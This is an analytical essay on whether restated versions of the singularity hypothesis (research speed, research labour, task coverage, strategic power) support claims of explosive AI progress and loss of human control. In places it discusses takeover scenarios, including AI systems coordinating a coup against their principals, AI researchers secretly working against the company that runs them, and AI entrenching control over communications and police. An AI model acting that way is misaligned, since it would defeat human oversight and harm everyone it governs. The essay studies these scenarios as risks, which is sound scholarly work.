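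Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee that anyone gains a decisive advantage either. If two developers went through an intelligence explosion at the same pace and shared most of what they learned, each might end up a thousand times as capable and still be unable to defeat the other. People could still lose control in such a case. Kokotajlo now pays less attention to decisive advantage and more to points of no return, after which people can no longer steer what happens. One possibility he describes is a coup in which many powerful AI systems, none far ahead of the rest, act together against the people they work for.

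## Do the restated versions support the conclusions drawn from the original?

Most people who argue about the singularity hypothesis care about its consequences. Kurzweil expected an end to ageing, hunger and poverty. Others expect machines to take control of the future away from people, or to kill everyone. Both kinds of argument combine a growth step, the claim that some quantity will grow very fast, with a consequence step, the claim that if it does, human history will change fundamentally or people will lose control of it.

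The consequence step needs an argument in both the original and the restated versions, though the need is easier to miss when the quantity is intelligence. Machines a thousand times as intelligent as people would presumably be in charge, much as people are in charge of chimpanzees, whereas it is less obvious what follows if a company has a thousand times as many AI researchers as before. But Thorstad asks defenders of the original version to explain why vastly more intelligent agents would have vast powers, and nobody can explain this without defining intelligence.

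Thorstad sets out the best-known argument for catastrophe, which he credits to Bostrom and Yudkowsky. On this argument, the singularity hypothesis implies that superintelligence will arrive suddenly, so one project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage and form a "singleton", a world with a single decision-maker at the top. The argument also has two premises about motives. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence, and the instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources. Restating the singularity hypothesis does not change these two premises, so if they are false, the argument fails under every version of the hypothesis.

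### The burden of proof

Thorstad's first reason for doubting the hypothesis is that it is an extraordinary claim, meaning one that is implausible before we look at the evidence for it, and so needs a great deal of evidence. It requires growth to stay exponential or hyperbolic until machines exceed people by as much as people exceed mice. He thinks we should give the hypothesis a low probability until its defenders do more than show that such growth is physically possible, that nothing rules it out, or that a few considerations point towards it.

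A less surprising version of the hypothesis needs less evidence, so evidence too weak to support the original may be enough to support the restatement, even without new measurements. Suppose the evidence is 20 times as likely if a claim is true as if it is false. It would raise a claim with a starting probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 2 percent, and one with a starting probability of 1 in 10 to about 69 percent.

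People also disagree about whether accelerating growth is extraordinary. One commenter on *Summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that condenses Thorstad's paper, cites a 2020 analysis by David Roodman, which suggests that growth has been hyperbolic over the long run of history. The commenter doesn't find it extraordinary that this pattern would roughly continue. In the comments on Riley Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad rejects a similar argument, replying that the fastest sustained growth anyone has seen is exponential, and that moving from a slower growth rate to a faster one is not accelerating growth.

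Both descriptions can fit the same record. If an economy grew at 0.1 percent a year for a very long time, then at 1 percent, then at 3 percent, growth in each phase would be exponential and growth overall would have sped up. To know whether a faster phase will follow, we need to know what caused the earlier ones. Another commenter thinks population growth was probably the main cause. More people had more ideas, and better technology supported more people. That loop has weakened as population growth has slowed. AI could strengthen it again, because a company can spend its income on running more AI researchers. But then history supports the prediction only if AI can replace human researchers, which is disputed.

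Counting the research effort makes the growth step easier to check. Bostrom justified the feedback in his curve by supposing that roughly constant effort had doubled the capacity of AI systems every 18 months, as Moore's law and better software might suggest. Improvements would then have become easier as systems improved. Thorstad answers that the effort was not constant, citing economists who found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. A doubling at the end of that period therefore took about 18 times as much work as one at the start. The model of software efficiency already includes this growing difficulty, as the exponent β.

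A commenter on Harris's post asks what evidence Thorstad would accept, short of an actual explosion. That is a fair question about intelligence, because there is no agreed way to measure it. For software efficiency, a well-measured return to research far above 1 would be strong evidence for an explosion before one had got very far.

### A weak and a strong version

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) reply to sceptics such as Thorstad by distinguishing a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one. Kirk-Giannini (2025) wrote on Bluesky, when announcing the paper, that there are more good arguments for the hypothesis, and fewer against it, than many philosophers assume.

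Kirk-Giannini and Davidson take the hypothesis to predict a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This differs from Thorstad's definition in all three components. The quantity that grows is technological progress instead of general intelligence, the growth is "rapid" instead of accelerating, and the prediction doesn't mention human destiny passing to machines. The strong version needs what they call "strong growth assumptions", which they defend separately with data and a mathematical model. The weak version is easier to defend, and they think the objections to it are much less convincing and that it is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety.

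Objections to growth would lose force against a more modest claim. Thorstad writes that diminishing research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". It threatens progress across many orders of magnitude, because a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds of improvement. His objection from physical limits would also lose force. He notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that they need more and more energy and increasingly expensive factories. These limits would eventually stop growth, but AI may have changed a great deal before then.

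The evidence for the strong version is less secure. A draft of the paper put the returns to research at 1.51 for linear programming. A reader pointed out that the cited study's central estimate appeared to be 1.077. Kirk-Giannini replied that he had meant to use the study's simpler calculation, which gives 1.66. He trusts that calculation more because it depends less on the choice of model.

All these figures are above 1, so the efficiency model predicts an explosion in each case, but progress would accelerate at very different rates. Suppose λ is 0.75 and the first doubling of efficiency takes four months. If the returns are 1.66, the tenth doubling takes about 19 days. If they are 1.077, it takes almost three months, an acceleration people might hardly notice.

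Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying depends on what happens if progress is rapid but falls short of the strong version. Suppose, for illustration, that the strong version has a 5 percent chance of being true, and that people would have an 80 percent chance of losing control if it were. The chance of losing control this way is then 4 percent. Suppose also that the weak version has a 50 percent chance of being true, including the 5 percent where the strong version is also true.

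| Chance of losing control when only the weak version is true | Overall chance of losing control |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 4% |
| 10% | 8.5% |
| 80% | 40% |

Replacing the strong version with the weak one cannot lower the overall chance, because every strong explosion is also a weak one. But it raises the chance substantially only if progress that is merely rapid is also dangerous. The evidence that makes the weak version more probable is about growth, so it does little to show which row of the table is right.

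### Is far more intellectual labour enough?

The commenter who cited Roodman agrees with Thorstad that the concept of intelligence is too vague to support tight arguments, and thinks the best arguments resemble economic ones. If investment in AI research makes a researcher's work cheaper fast enough, research progress could grow hyperbolically. This wouldn't establish that machines will be orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But the commenter argues on *Summary* that, for practical purposes, it "does a great deal of work" to show that AI will supply orders of magnitude more intellectual labour than people do.

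In the paper, Thorstad separates his target from what he calls "weaker economic claims", which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. He was less patient on the forum, where a commenter argued that standard models of economic growth predict hyperbolic growth if AI can do most useful work. Thorstad answered that his paper was about the technological singularity, not the economic one, and that he was happy to leave the economic question to economists, who he said were mostly sceptical. The commenter replied that technology is the main cause of long-run growth, so the two are hard to separate.

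Thorstad is entitled to choose his target, especially since Chalmers and Bostrom defended the version he criticizes. But if he sets the economic version aside, his paper doesn't refute people who rely on that version. His division also leaves no obvious place for the software loop, which uses an economist's equation to make a claim about AI research.

Others in the discussion of Harris's *Summary against the singularity hypothesis* questioned the consequence step. One pointed out that the main reason to expect rapid economic growth is that AI might do the work people do now, and that showing such AI could overpower us would take a further argument. Another proposed defining the singularity hypothesis as the claim that growth will speed up a lot, for example that the economy will grow more than tenfold within a decade (over about 26 percent a year). This commenter thinks the claim deserves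 the name "singularity" but is compatible with people remaining "easily and robustly in control".

Some defenders of the growth version agree that it doesn't settle who is in control. Thorstad is right to call the economic claims weaker in that sense, but they still matter, since an economy ten times as large within ten years would affect almost everyone.

### What each restatement leaves to prove

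The table compares the four restatements using the tests set out at the start and Thorstad's objections to growth.

| | Research speed | Research labour | Task coverage | Strategic power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is the quantity defined? | Yes, given a reference path | Yes, for work of a fixed quality | Yes, given a task list, weights and pass mark | Yes, as a threshold |
| Is there a feedback loop? | Yes, in AI research | Yes, and explosive if returns exceed 1 | Yes, if the list includes AI research | Not part of the claim |
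| Can growth continue over a large range? | Undefined beyond what people could achieve | Perhaps, until chips or experiments run short | No, it stops at 100% | Not needed |
| Is there a historic consequence? | Probably, but people may stay in control | Depends on what the labour can do, and for whom | Probably for the economy, less clearly for control | Yes, almost by definition |
| Ideas get harder to find | Largely cancels out | Already in the model | May delay the last tasks | Slows rivals too |
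| Bottlenecks | Cap the multiplier | Can prevent an explosion | Cap the speed of the whole job | Delay weapons and factories |
| Physical limits | Slow experiments | Limit the number of chips | Don't stop AI from matching people | Affect every side |
| Performance grows more slowly than computing power | Doesn't apply | Limits what extra researchers achieve | Slows the rise in coverage | Makes a lead in computing worth less |

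The growing difficulty of ideas has little effect on the research speed multiplier, because the multiplier compares two paths to the same discoveries. If a discovery takes twice as much work as expected, it also takes people working without AI longer. Thorstad's objection therefore implies that the explosion might come later, or make less progress in a year, but not that the multiplier would be lower.

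Research speed also makes the consequence step easier to picture, because we can compare a century of progress in a decade with a real century. Between 1925 and 2025 people invented nuclear weapons, antibiotics and computers, and the world changed fundamentally, but people were still running it at the end. Fast research could therefore transform history without producing Thorstad's discontinuity, after which our fate depends largely on how we interact with artificial agents. To conclude that people would lose control, a defender has to add that AI would choose the direction of research, or that institutions would fail to keep up, as MacAskill and Moorhouse fear. Institutional failure may lead the people in charge to make terrible decisions, but that is different from machines taking over.

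The most important thing about research labour is whom it serves. A million AI researchers would make a company more powerful if they did what it asked, but would threaten it, and perhaps everyone else, if they secretly worked against it. We can't tell from the number of researchers which of these would happen, or how much they could achieve outside a computer. Thorstad reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, after inflation, fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Some of that money goes on testing drugs in patients, which more researchers might not speed up much.

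Even so, describing AI's powers in terms of research labour partly meets Thorstad's demand for an explanation of them. We know roughly what it means for a thousand times as many people to work on a problem, and we can look for past cases in which effort rose a great deal, but there are no past cases of a thousandfold increase in intelligence.

The task coverage version supports some conclusions better than the original did. Thorstad discusses the worry that a few technology companies would control most of the economy, while workers competing with AI could no longer demand even subsistence wages. One proposed remedy is a windfall clause, which would oblige companies to redistribute profits above a certain level. He thinks windfall clauses become less urgent as we expect slower or less dramatic progress in AI. But wages would fall because AI did people's jobs cheaply, which doesn't require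 it to be orders of magnitude more intelligent than anyone. Doubting the singularity hypothesis is therefore only a weak reason to worry less about wages.

The share of tasks that AI performs is weaker evidence about who is in control. People who are no longer needed have less bargaining power, because striking or refusing orders has no effect, but humans may still direct the AI. To conclude that machines would be in charge, a defender of the hypothesis has to show that nobody could take the work back. That might be true of running power grids or armies, but it is much less likely to be true of data entry.

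Strategic power reverses the pattern. If one party can defeat all the others, it can obviously change history, so the consequence step needs almost no further argument. The growth step then requires an explanation of how anyone would get so far ahead. Thorstad argues that this will be harder to explain for defenders who give up the singularity hypothesis, because slower progress gives rivals more time, a point Bostrom accepts.

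### Does the defender argue for one claim and conclude another?

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson openly distinguish the modest version of the hypothesis from the bold one, and conclude only that both deserve serious attention in discussions of how AI capabilities will grow. It therefore seems unfair to accuse them of arguing for something modest, such as faster software research, and then concluding that machines will soon rule the world. An abstract titled *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* is similarly limited. It describes the most extreme scenarios as "highly improbable" but presents it as credible that recursive self-improvement could change AI's abilities quickly in ways that matter for safety.

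Their claim that the weak version is nearly as worrying is bolder and needs its own argument. The best one is probably that governments and companies take months or years to test a new ability, agree on rules and build defences. If AI took a few months instead of ten years to become able to break into most computer systems, much of that work would be unfinished when it was needed, even if the acceleration then stopped. This makes rapid progress dangerous, but the danger might not be permanent, since people could recover from a disaster they had failed to prevent.

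The complaint is fairer when a change of vocabulary brings back an old conclusion. For instance, someone who calls Ord's labour explosion an intelligence explosion can easily go on to talk about superintelligence, although the model only adds more researchers of the same quality. Davidson similarly moves from AI that can do every cognitive task to superintelligence within a year, using a reason about the amount of research to support a conclusion about how far AI would surpass people. Defenders of a restatement most need evidence for the link between that reason and that conclusion.

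### Did the safety argument ever need accelerating growth?

Defenders complain in turn that sceptics have refuted a claim about growth that the argument for danger never needed. They argue that a machine able to overpower people would be dangerous whether its abilities grew hyperbolically, exponentially or linearly. On this view the scale objection also matters little. Walsh (2016) raises it in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* and calls it a mathematical "quibble". The objection is correct, but "quibble" is the right word for anyone who needs only a threshold claim.

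A commenter on *Summary* put a version of this to Thorstad, asking why growth had to be sustained and why a few days of explosive growth wouldn't be enough. Thorstad answered that a discontinuity in human history requires sustained growth. Without it, he said, we get something like the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but hardly a discontinuity. The only alternative he saw was one or a few sudden leaps to superintelligence, which he thought were harder to defend and would mean abandoning recursive self-improvement, the traditional basis of the hypothesis. The commenter replied that the discontinuity comes when people are no longer the most intelligent agents and no longer control their own fate.

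Part of this disagreement is about the word "sustained". Thorstad's definition requires growth over a large range, not over many years, so the commenter's few days of growth could meet it if the growth is fast enough. On Bostrom's illustrative curve, for example, the tenth doubling takes less than a day. The rest of the disagreement is substantive, because the commenter has replaced a claim about range with a claim about a threshold.

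The threshold version changes what follows from Thorstad's scepticism. He argues that without the singularity hypothesis, the danger is more distant and there is less reason to act on it now. Safety research on today's systems might be useless for future ones, just as safety methods for logic-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning. Later generations would also know more and have more money. These are good reasons to wait if the danger is far away, but the shape of growth doesn't determine how far away it is. Suppose a quantity must rise a hundredfold before AI becomes dangerous. If it doubles every year at a constant growth rate, it reaches that threshold in less than seven years. If it follows a curve shaped like Bostrom's that becomes infinite in thirty years, it reaches the threshold in the thirtieth year. To decide whether to act now, we need to know how close the threshold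 is, and arguments against growth far beyond it hardly help.

With the strong claim, though, defenders didn't have to say how much ability is enough. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) shows why this is attractive. It uses "weak" and "strong" differently from Kirk-Giannini and Davidson. In a weak singularity, machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and in a strong one, it approaches infinity in finite time. The paper favors the strong definition because people may disagree about which value counts as a singularity, and a quantity that goes to infinity passes any value they choose.

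This does not quite remove the ambiguity. A quantity can go to infinity on one scale while some abilities remain out of reach, as in the earlier example of machines whose scores double forever without their ever managing a harder task. But the idea explains why defenders were drawn to such extreme growth. If nobody knows what level of ability it would take to overpower humanity, the safest premise is that a machine will pass every level. A defender who gives up that premise has to say which level is enough.

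The threshold also exists only if the systems involved can at least be ranked. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that Kurzweil and Bostrom seem to treat intelligence as one-dimensional, so that any two agents can be ranked, though neither discusses intelligence at length in his book. The commenter who spoke of people no longer being "the smartest agents" makes the same assumption. If AI's abilities are as uneven as Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect, there may be no day on which people stop being the smartest agents.

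Naming the abilities that matter avoids this assumption. Thorstad discusses a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that replaces Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary ones, including hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad approves of arguments that AI could cause catastrophe without relying on the singularity hypothesis, but he thinks this one needs much more detail. It would have to show that AI could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future, not just cause financial disasters, manipulate people or fire weapons. He notes growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that.

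The comparison with nuclear weapons is a strong reply to the claim that ordinary abilities could cause extinction, but a weaker reply to the claim that they could lead to a permanent loss of control. Nuclear weapons can destroy a government but can't run a country afterwards, whereas AI systems that already operated a country's communications, factories and police might not need to destroy much to keep control of them. Defenders of the second claim would still have to explain how AI systems came to operate all three and why nobody stopped them.
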